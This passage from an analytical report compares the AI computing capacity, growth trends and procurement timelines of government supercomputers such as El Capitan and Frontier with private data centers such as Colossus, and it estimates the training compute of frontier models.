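No comparable study covers the period after March 2025, but Epoch AI tracks the largest company data centers. It lists ten successive records for computing capacity between August 2024 and May 2026, rising from 80,000 to 760,000 H100 equivalents. The best fit is growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Because the sizes and dates are estimates, Epoch AI refitted the trend 1,000 times, varying them at random, and most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

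These records describe sites, which may hold more than one machine, but the two sources agree where they overlap. Both list Colossus at 200,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025. The next table compares El Capitan's 44,000 H100 equivalents with the largest site at several dates. The last row comes from Epoch AI's ranking for November 2026, and the other rows come from its list of records.

| Date | Largest known site | H100 equivalents | El Capitan as a share |
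|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 22% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 15% |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 12% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 690,000 | 6% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 4% |

Another Epoch AI estimate puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which would lower the final share to 3%. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) supports Epoch AI's smaller estimate. It puts Colossus 2 at about 14 times the capacity of a Huawei site with 81,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 1.1 million.

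Company machines have kept growing at roughly their old pace. Epoch AI, which measures speed at 8 bits, puts their growth at 3.3-fold a year, and the corresponding rate in the earlier study by Pilz and colleagues was 3.2-fold. That study's 2.7-fold figure is lower mostly because it uses different units. The gap has widened faster because public machines have not become faster. Colossus was four and a half times as fast as El Capitan in March 2025, and Colossus 2 is now about 25 times as fast.

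That comparison overstates the long-run rate. Governments buy their largest machines years apart, so the gap grows as fast as private machines do between purchases and shrinks when a new public machine arrives. If public machines had stayed on their 1.9-fold trend, the largest would have had about 160,000 H100 equivalents by November 2026, two years after El Capitan's debut, or 14% of the capacity of Colossus 2. No public machine on the TOP500 is close to 160,000.

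The gap in electrical power is similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first as of November, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, excluding cooling. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts during its Linpack run, about a thirty-fifth as much. New Carlisle may use well below its capacity on a given day. Epoch AI expects estimates of this kind to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

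Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which perform fewer 8-bit operations per second per watt than the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2.

### How reliable the site estimates are

Some owners disclose how many chips they have installed, as SpaceXAI did for both Colossus sites. For most other sites, Epoch AI works from satellite images. Cottier and Bye describe the process for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and took that as the limit on the power the computers inside could draw. They then worked out how many chips that power could support, using Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chip models the company would have had available.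 They estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The gap between public and private machines is narrower in China than in America. LineShine, the public machine in Shenzhen, has at most the AI capacity of about 23,500 H100s, and Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has three or four times as much. Colossus 2 has 25 times El Capitan's capacity, but Horinger has less than twice El Capitan's, so the American gap mainly reflects how much American companies have spent.

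Epoch AI's forecasts for individual sites deserve more caution than its estimates of what already exists. In its records, Epoch AI projected that four sites would each have roughly a million H100 equivalents by mid-November 2026. Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, are at that level in the latest ranking. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, are not among the top five, so they must have fewer than 637,000. Prometheus held the record in May with an estimated 760,000, so Epoch AI has presumably revised that figure down. Its earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, about a quarter more than the current ranking gives.

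Removing Prometheus from the records would barely change the trend, since New Carlisle had already reached 690,000 in March. Growth from the first record in August 2024 to Colossus 2's present size has been about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI projects that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Given the record so far, those dates could easily slip. A pause of about a year would give governments a rare chance to narrow the gap, if they had a large machine ready to install.

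### The public share today

There is no up-to-date measurement of the public share. Epoch AI has retired the dataset behind the 15% figure and directs readers to its data center records, which mostly cover sites planned for at least 100 megawatts. El Capitan is far too small to qualify.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the public total has kept growing 1.8-fold a year, a rough extrapolation suggests that the public share has fallen by almost two-thirds since March 2025, from 15% to about 5%, or from the lower bound of 1.5–3% to between 0.5% and 1%. As a partial check, all the machines on the TOP500 list, including those that companies own, make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so a public share as high as 5% would require a good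 deal of capacity that has never appeared on the list.

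## How much compute does frontier training now use?

El Capitan, the US government's largest machine for AI, could deliver about 1.4×10^26 FLOP to a single training run in 90 days. The evidence seems to conflict on whether that is enough to train a frontier model. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, which El Capitan could deliver in about 66 days.

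### The largest known run

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth per year. Among the top five models, compute has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better ones and training for longer. Training time can't keep growing for long, because Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027.

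The largest training run that Epoch AI identifies is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the record in September 2026, but it also listed New Carlisle as the largest data center, so it may have been several months out of date. The November update lists no record.

If growth had continued at fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would now be about 5×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could support a run of that size, since it could deliver between 7×10^27 and 9×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8 bits, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates of its size is right. But no developer has disclosed such a run, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore well supported until early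 2025 and partly extrapolated after that.

Even the figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate on xAI's statements about training Grok-3, which it describes as "often vague", and on assumptions about how much the company had scaled up. It estimated 246 million H100-hours, costing about $490 million. At 40% utilisation, those hours would yield 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 7.0×10^26 in 8-bit, so 5×10^26 is a reasonable middle value. El Capitan would need nearly eight months to supply the same number of hours.

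### Estimating a run from outside

If a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, anyone can work out the training compute. For many closed models, neither pair of numbers is public, so Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

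Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models of known compute one at a time and estimating each from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Meta's Llama-3 405B was 2.6×10^25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8×10^25, while the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

The method is probably less accurate for current models than it was in those tests. Training methods keep improving, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch AI also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they work through a problem at length before answering, and that extra computing raises their scores. Most frontier models are now reasoning models.

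The remaining estimates often rest on comparisons with other models. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, took 1.5×10^26 FLOP. It reasoned that the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1–4×10^25 FLOP and that Opus 4 might be similar in scale to its rivals' newest models. Epoch labels the estimate "speculative", its least precise category.

Estimates of a model's training compute can also vary widely by method. One Epoch AI list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP. But in a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2×10^26 and 5.6×10^26 FLOP. El Capitan could have reached the listed figure in six weeks, but would have needed about a year to reach the top of that range.

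### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less.

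*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a program rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. The post links to a clarification by McCandlish on X. The claim would be much weaker if it left out this stage.

"Most" allows for exceptions, but neither report lists any. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. These runs are hard to judge from outside. Nesov had previously estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3×10^26 FLOP, and he now thinks that was several times too high.

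The disclosure shows that Anthropic advanced the frontier during the year with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't show that anyone could train the best model of late 2026 with that little compute, because, if Nesov is right, the exceptions include Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic had a motive to publish the figures, since they support its campaign for lower legal compute thresholds, but they are still better evidence than any outside estimate.

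### Why the largest model is often not the best

The fivefold trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are often not the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so most of these models used less than about 6×10^25 FLOP.

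Reinforcement learning explains much of this. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. They then found ways to train models to reason, which cut the pretraining needed for the same performance to about a tenth. In Epoch AI's illustration, with $2 million spent on refining each model, one that cost $20 million to pretrain could match one that cost $200 million.

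Kaplan's article, which 机器之心 summarises, contains direct evidence of the effect. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902. But o3, a reasoning model, scores higher on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with 149 against 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

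By contrast, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improved methods its competitors were using. xAI did invest in reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it had used ten times as much computing power on this as for Grok-3. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs.

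This dip in compute could be temporary. In 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs, because compute for reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan now thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. Anthropic has nonetheless planned a new pretraining run, though it recently postponed it by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which would take El Capitan more than two and a half years.

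### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

The faster algorithmic efficiency rises, the sooner a smaller machine can reproduce a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

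The 2024 study measured how much less pretraining compute a model needs each year to predict text equally well. The later study put many benchmarks on a single scale and measured how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same level on it. The later rate also captures progress after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, so it should be higher. It is also far less certain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Developers may also have inflated it by training their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

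For a public laboratory, the compute needed to match a given model probably falls about sixfold a year if its staff know how to do modern reinforcement learning, and threefold if they can only match companies' pretraining. In the 17 months since Grok 4's release, the compute needed for a model as good as Grok 4 would have fallen to about 1.1×10^26 FLOP at the threefold rate and 4×10^25 FLOP at the sixfold rate. El Capitan could deliver either amount in 90 days.

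Neither rate is fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few large changes. At 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers accounted for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest. The gains also depended on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be only about 20-fold for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP.

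Public machines can train at scales far above that, so the dependence on size shouldn't hurt them much. Uneven progress matters more. A yearly rate averages over occasional jumps, and a laboratory that misses one could fall years further behind than the formula for its lag predicts. Both of the changes just described were published, so anyone could copy them, but a company may keep the next one to itself.

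### The compute around the final run

A model's training compute covers only its final training run. Before that run, developers experiment at many sizes, generate training data with other models, and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to an expensive run.

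Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and a further $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's spending with that of two much smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed theirs before listing on the stock exchange.

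| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares measure spending, which roughly tracks the time chips are in use. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run's share of the arithmetic is probably larger than its share of the cost. The OpenAI figures also rely partly on projections the company gave investors, and they predate most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

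The computing power that each leading developer uses gives a sense of the total. These are the estimates for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a comparison to El Capitan's 44,000 H100 equivalents:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Multiple of El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 36 |
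| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 23 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 14 |

The totals include computing used for serving users, which a public laboratory may not need to do at any scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving users and research in 2025. The research half alone was equivalent to about 20 El Capitans. At Anthropic, research and training took most of that year's computing budget, according to Epoch AI.

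### Copying one run or keeping up with a research programme

At 16-bit precision, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan 66 days. Anthropic could complete it in about two and a half days if it could devote all the computing power it used at the end of 2025 to the run. It could therefore try dozens of ideas at near-full scale in the time a public laboratory needs to try one.

If the public laboratory had to find its own methods, and its final run took a tenth of its research computing, as at OpenAI, the whole programme would occupy El Capitan for 660 days. By then, companies would have moved on to newer models. The laboratory couldn't save much time by testing only on a small scale, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI counts large-scale tests among the main advantages of developers with a lot of compute.

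There is little evidence that companies behind the frontier get by with fewer experiments, though they should need fewer because they can copy what others have found to work. Denain and Wu expected these companies to devote a larger share of their research computing to final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would have been about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. Scarce compute can also encourage invention, and Epoch AI credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with several techniques that save compute.

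Counting only the final run can also miss the contribution of a larger model whose output was used to train a smaller one. Epoch AI warns that the usual measures of training compute often leave this out. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have used Mythos to improve one of its Opus models in this way. If so, a public laboratory that copied only the Opus run would need another source of equally good training data. Denain and Wu, citing Anthropic's disclosure, report that MiniMax got such data by collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, but a government could hardly build a national programme on doing that without permission.

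Anthropic's spending shows that a research programme can be expensive even when its training runs are modest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about sixteen times what El Capitan cost, and the spending is growing fourfold a year.

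## Why do governments take years to install a supercomputer?

In April 2018, the US Department of Energy asked companies for bids to build El Capitan. The machine began classified work in March 2025, almost seven years later. xAI reported building the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Most of El Capitan's seven years went into developing and building hardware around a chip that did not exist when the department signed the contract, whereas xAI filled an old factory with chips that Nvidia was already selling. Procurement rules account for only a small part of the difference.

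### Four purchases

| Machine | Request for proposals | Contract announced | In service | Years from request to service | Contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 6 January 2014 | 14 November 2014 | January 2019 | 5.0 | $325 million, shared with a second machine |
| Frontier | 9 April 2018 | May 2019 | 5 April 2023 | 5.0 | $600 million |
| El Capitan | 9 April 2018 | 13 August 2019 | March 2025 | 6.9 | $600 million |
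| JUPITER | 17 January 2023 | 3 October 2023 | November 2025 | 2.8 | €273 million |

Oak Ridge unveiled Summit in June 2018, but Oak Ridge Today reported that it would not be fully open to scientists until January 2019. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later counted 2023 as Summit's fifth production year, which is consistent with a January 2019 start. JUPITER's end date is the month the TOP500 listed it at one exaflop/s, so users may have had full access somewhat earlier or later.

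The prices aren't quite comparable. The $325 million covered both Summit and its sister machine at Livermore, Sierra, FedScoop reported when the Department of Energy (2014) announced the awards. JUPITER's price includes maintenance. ParTec (2023), one of its two suppliers, put the cost of the system and six years of operation at €500 million.

### From a stated need to a signed contract

A purchase begins when a laboratory makes its case for a new machine, far in advance. *CORAL Acquisition Update* (Bland, 2014), a presentation to the department's scientific advisers, showed Summit arriving in 2017 and a successor five to ten times faster in 2022. That successor became Frontier, so Oak Ridge had a planned arrival date for it more than three years before asking for bids.

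The laboratory then turns the need into technical requirements. For Frontier's successor, Oak Ridge's staff measured how people used the existing machines. Users wrote about 1.5 times the capacity of the graphics chips' memory to storage each day and wanted to keep the data for 60 days, so the new machine would need storage equal to 90 times that memory. This work started in earnest only after Oak Ridge had accepted Frontier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a first draft, *Technical Requirements Document for OLCF-6*, in September 2023, and the request for proposals followed in July 2024, according to the laboratory's *DOE opens bids to construct ORNL's next generation supercomputer* (2024). The five to seven years in the table don't include this preparation.

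Budget approval overlaps with the bidding. The Department of Energy expected Frontier and El Capitan to cost $400–600 million each, but warned that future amounts depended on Congress (*Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers*, 2018). Larzelere's *Exascale USA* (2018) reported that the House and Senate appropriations committees approved exascale money for the next fiscal year in late May, as the bids came in. Congress approves such money one year at a time, so a five-year project needs approval repeatedly.

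EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, paid half the cost of JUPITER, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC JU's *New call for tender* (2023) also shows that choosing a host took a year, from the invitation to candidates in December 2021 to the announcement of an agreement with the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in December 2022. JUPITER took 3.9 years from that invitation.

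The competition itself is fairly quick. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore jointly issued the request that led to Summit, and gave suppliers six weeks to reply. More than 100 experts then assessed the bids, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne, and Livermore (CORAL)*. They gave most weight to how fast each machine would probably run the laboratories' scientific programs, and also considered price, schedule and risk. Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs, in case one failed. The contracts came ten months after the request.

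### From contract to first users

Laboratories prepare the building while the supplier develops the machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says workers had to remove almost 200 tonnes of an old supercomputer, Titan, to make room for Frontier. Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* reports that Livermore built power and cooling for 85 megawatts, finishing on time in 2022 and within a $100 million budget. The main hardware for Livermore's supercomputer, El Capitan, did not arrive until 2024, so the building can't have caused the delay.

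Frontier's delivery slipped by about three months. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* describes a factory visit in May 2021, two months before the planned delivery date, when the manufacturer listed 150 essential parts it could not find. The team had secured most of the processors by ordering early and using the Defense Production Act, a US law that can give government orders priority. The missing parts were mostly cheap ones, such as voltage regulators and oscillators, which had run short during the pandemic. The 74 cabinets arrived between 24 September and 18 October.

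El Capitan slipped much further. Its contract called for delivery by late 2022 and a speed of more than 1.5 exaflop/s, according to *NNSA taps Cray for $600M supercomputer project at Lawrence Livermore Natl Lab* (Martin, 2019). The first components reached Livermore in July 2023, according to *El Capitan Supercomputer Installation at Livermore Has Begun* (insideHPC, 2023). The processors arrived between March and May 2024. In return for the wait, the laboratory got a machine with a peak of 2.79 exaflop/s, nearly twice the contract's minimum.

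Testing comes next. Oak Ridge's engineers could not assemble all of Frontier until every part had arrived, and at first it kept crashing. In mid-May 2022 it was still running at little more than half its target speed. An analyst then found that each processor was searching through a list of addresses before handling a message, because someone had left a debugging option on in a software library. With the option off, Frontier passed one exaflop/s on 27 May. The laboratory formally accepted it in December (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2023) and opened it to all its user programmes in April 2023. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022) had reported a planned opening date of 1 January.

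*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists 13 named test programs for El Capitan, including simulations of molecules, fluids and the Earth's climate. Only one of them trains neural networks. Livermore accepted the machine in October 2024, let people use it for unclassified work, and moved it to the classified network in March 2025.

The two machines that came out of the 2018 competition spent their time as follows:

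| Stage | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Request to contract | 13 months | 16 months |
| Contract to last main delivery | 29 months | 57 months |
| Last main delivery to acceptance | 14 months | 5 months |
| Acceptance to service | 4 months | 5 months |
| Total | 60 months | 83 months |

The competition took about a fifth of the schedule for both Frontier and El Capitan. Waiting for hardware took about half of Frontier's schedule and more than two-thirds of El Capitan's.

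### How Colossus took 122 days

The 122-day figure comes from Elon Musk, who announced in early September 2024 that 100,000 H100s were online (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia and *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) have repeated it. It's unclear when the 122 days began. Counting back from the announcement gives early May, but Fortune reports that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. The figure also probably leaves out the time xAI spent raising money and securing the chips, which a public project's timeline would include.

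Even so, Colossus went up far faster than any of the public machines. It took 19 days from the first rack of chips to the start of training, according to Nvidia figures quoted by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. Frontier took 245 days from its first cabinet to its exaflop run. The two milestones differ because training can begin on part of a machine and resume from a saved copy after a crash, while Frontier's test needed nearly the whole machine to work without interruption. Frontier's engineers were also the first to run its chips at that scale, whereas Colossus used Nvidia's H100, which had been on the market since 2022.

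Using an existing building also helped xAI move quickly. The company used a former appliance factory and doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl.

JUPITER's Nvidia chips belong to the same generation as the H100 and needed no long development for the project. It went from contract to full speed in 25 months, about half the time Frontier took from contract to service but six times as long as Colossus took. It was also about a year later than planned. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) gives 2024 as the expected launch date. Buying an existing chip seems to save years, but it doesn't bring a public project down to a few months.

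### What the delay costs

Suppose a government sets out to match the leading company machine and opens its own T years later. If it fixes the design on the first day, and the leader becomes g times faster each year, the leader will be g^T times faster than the public machine when it opens. At the 2.7-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found for company machines, a five-year purchase gives

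2.7^5 ≈ 140

The public machine would open with 0.7% of the leader's speed.

A sensible contract avoids most of that loss by letting the buyer take the newest chips at delivery. The government's budget is then the main constraint. The hardware cost of the leading machines has grown 1.9-fold a year, or

1.9^5 ≈ 25

over five years, so a budget that would have bought the leading machine at the start buys about 4% of one at the end. The remaining factor of about six comes from chips that do more work per dollar, which a flexible contract lets the government share. This split is approximate, because the cost trend covers public as well as company machines.

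The same calculation for other purchase times shows how many times faster the leader would be on opening day:

| Time from decision to service | Design fixed at the start | Only the budget fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days, like Colossus | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 years, like JUPITER | 16 | 6 |
| 5 years, like Summit and Frontier | 140 | 25 |
| 6.9 years, like El Capitan | 950 | 84 |

Real contracts fall between the two columns. The 2014 announcement promised 0.15 exaflop/s for Summit, and Oak Ridge got 0.2. El Capitan improved more, partly because it was delayed so long.

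El Capitan also compared much better with its rivals than the table implies, because Colossus was only about four and a half times as fast when El Capitan's classified work began. In 2018 public machines still led, and the department budgeted about three times what Summit had cost, so it started with an advantage that a government starting today wouldn't have. If the cost trend held, a government that began in March 2025, when Colossus had cost about $7 billion, would have needed to budget about $170 billion for a machine that matched the leader when it opened five years later.

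Delay does the most harm after the chips arrive, because the buyer can no longer exchange them for better ones. If the leader's speed grows 2.7-fold a year, it gains about 9% a month. At that rate, the leader would have become more than four times faster during the 18 months between Frontier's last delivery and its opening to users, and 2.3 times faster during El Capitan's ten-month wait.

A machine keeps falling further behind the leader throughout its service life. Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to run Summit for five years but kept it for a sixth because it was still among the fastest machines in the country and scientists still wanted it, according to the lab's *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024). At 2.7-fold annual growth, the leader's speed grows by another factor of 140 over five years. A machine that opened with 4% of the leader's speed would retire with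 0.03% and would average less than 1% over the five years.

Summit lost ground more slowly, because companies began the period behind it. When Summit retired in November 2024, Colossus had about 28 times its 16-bit speed. El Capitan is a better guide to the future. It went from 22% to 4% of the largest private site's capacity in 21 months, which means the largest private capacity grew about 2.7-fold a year. Livermore's staff chose an operating system that they expect to support El Capitan for at least ten years.

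### What the slow steps protect

Competing bids are the main check on the price of a machine nobody has built before. They may explain part of the steep discount on Summit's graphics chips, though the size of the order probably helped too.

The rule requiring different designs protects the laboratories from a supplier's failure. Oak Ridge had planned Titan around an Intel chip, but Intel canceled the chip before making any. The laboratory then switched to graphics chips, which its engineers considered a gamble.

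Long testing seems to make the machines more reliable. Frontier was available for 99.65% of its scheduled time in its first nine months of production, against a target of 85%. Oak Ridge's staff wrote 13 tests to run separately on each of Frontier's 9,408 computers, and these found dozens of faulty parts that the ordinary checks had missed. A company can do some of this testing while it trains models. Livermore has less freedom to do so because it must settle how El Capitan will run before moving it to a classified network.

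The need for 64-bit arithmetic probably explains more of the wait than any procurement rule. Frontier's contract required more than 1.5 exaflop/s at 64 bits. Summit delivered 0.2 exaflop/s for 13 megawatts, so reaching 1.5 with the same technology would have taken seven and a half Summits and nearly 100 megawatts, and Oak Ridge had to wait for better chips. A government that wanted a machine only for AI could buy whatever chips were on sale and skip most of that wait, but its weapons and climate scientists would gain much less from it.

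Lockwood, who left a US public computing center for Microsoft, thinks public laboratories are slow mainly because their users are less demanding than paying customers. In informal notes, he argues that if the Frontier supercomputer is late, some scientists wait six to twelve months for a larger simulation, while an AI company can lose very large sums from a delay of a few months. He also argues that governments choose data center sites for political reasons, while companies can build wherever there is space, power and cooling.

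The Frontier project partly supports Lockwood's point about urgency. In early 2022, with the deadline for the TOP500 approaching, about 50 engineers and other experts worked on the machine in 16-hour shifts, seven days a week. They raised its speed from 0.61 to 1.1 exaflop/s in the last two weeks of May. But after the machine set its record, ordinary users waited another ten months for access. More urgency might have shortened that wait, but it could not have sped up chip production.

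### Attempts to go faster

The three laboratories issued a joint request for Summit, a reform meant to streamline procurement and spare suppliers from answering separate requests. They did the same in 2018, but neither resulting machine entered service sooner after the request than Summit had. The reform may have reduced the work involved without making the process faster, because the competition was never the longest stage.

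Early test machines have a better record. Livermore installed small versions of El Capitan from 2021 onwards so its staff could fix software problems before the full machine arrived. El Capitan entered service ten months after its last main delivery, compared with 18 months for Frontier. The improvement can't be credited to the test machines alone. The supplier's engineers had just built Frontier, and one of them told Auten and Epperly that what they had learned there helped. They also weren't working on El Capitan during the worst of the pandemic.

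To get a building faster, Jülich ordered a modular data center three months after the contract for JUPITER, according to Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024). JUPITER had the shortest timeline of the four machines, but it also used chips from an existing generation, and the dates don't show how much time each choice saved.

Phased upgrades would let a laboratory replace chips while keeping the same building, storage and network. The Department of Energy's 2018 request allowed for upgrading Aurora at Argonne, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory later considered upgrading Frontier instead of relying only on a new machine. Oak Ridge dropped the idea in January 2024, according to the revision history in its *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document*. None of the four purchases in the table tested this approach. At xAI, adding 100,000 chips to a working site took about three-quarters as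 long as the first 100,000.

The department has since turned to partnerships with suppliers. FedScoop reported that AMD and HPE would provide new machines at Oak Ridge, including one in early 2026 at "record speeds". Lux, the first of them, was on the TOP500 by November 2026. It is much smaller than Frontier, so even installing it quickly wouldn't prove that the approach works for the largest machines.

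A direct award, in which the government negotiates with one supplier instead of holding a competition, would have a limited effect on its own. All four machines went through a competition, which took nine to 16 months. Skipping Frontier's would have saved at most 13 months, and less in practice, because Oak Ridge would still have had to negotiate a contract. If the leading machine's cost grows 1.9-fold a year, it roughly doubles in 13 months.

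## Which public AI machines are running, contracted or only proposed?

Governments are buying several new supercomputers, but the largest AI machines they plan depend on private money. The US government's Argonne laboratory wants a centre with 100,000 AI chips and hopes private investors will pay for most of it. Most of the machines governments are buying outright are much smaller or have no published chip count.

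Ten of the largest public machines now running have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.7×10^20 FLOP/s. That is less than xAI's Colossus had in March 2025 and about 15% of what Colossus 2 has now. Including smaller public machines would raise the total somewhat.

### Putting advertised speeds on one scale

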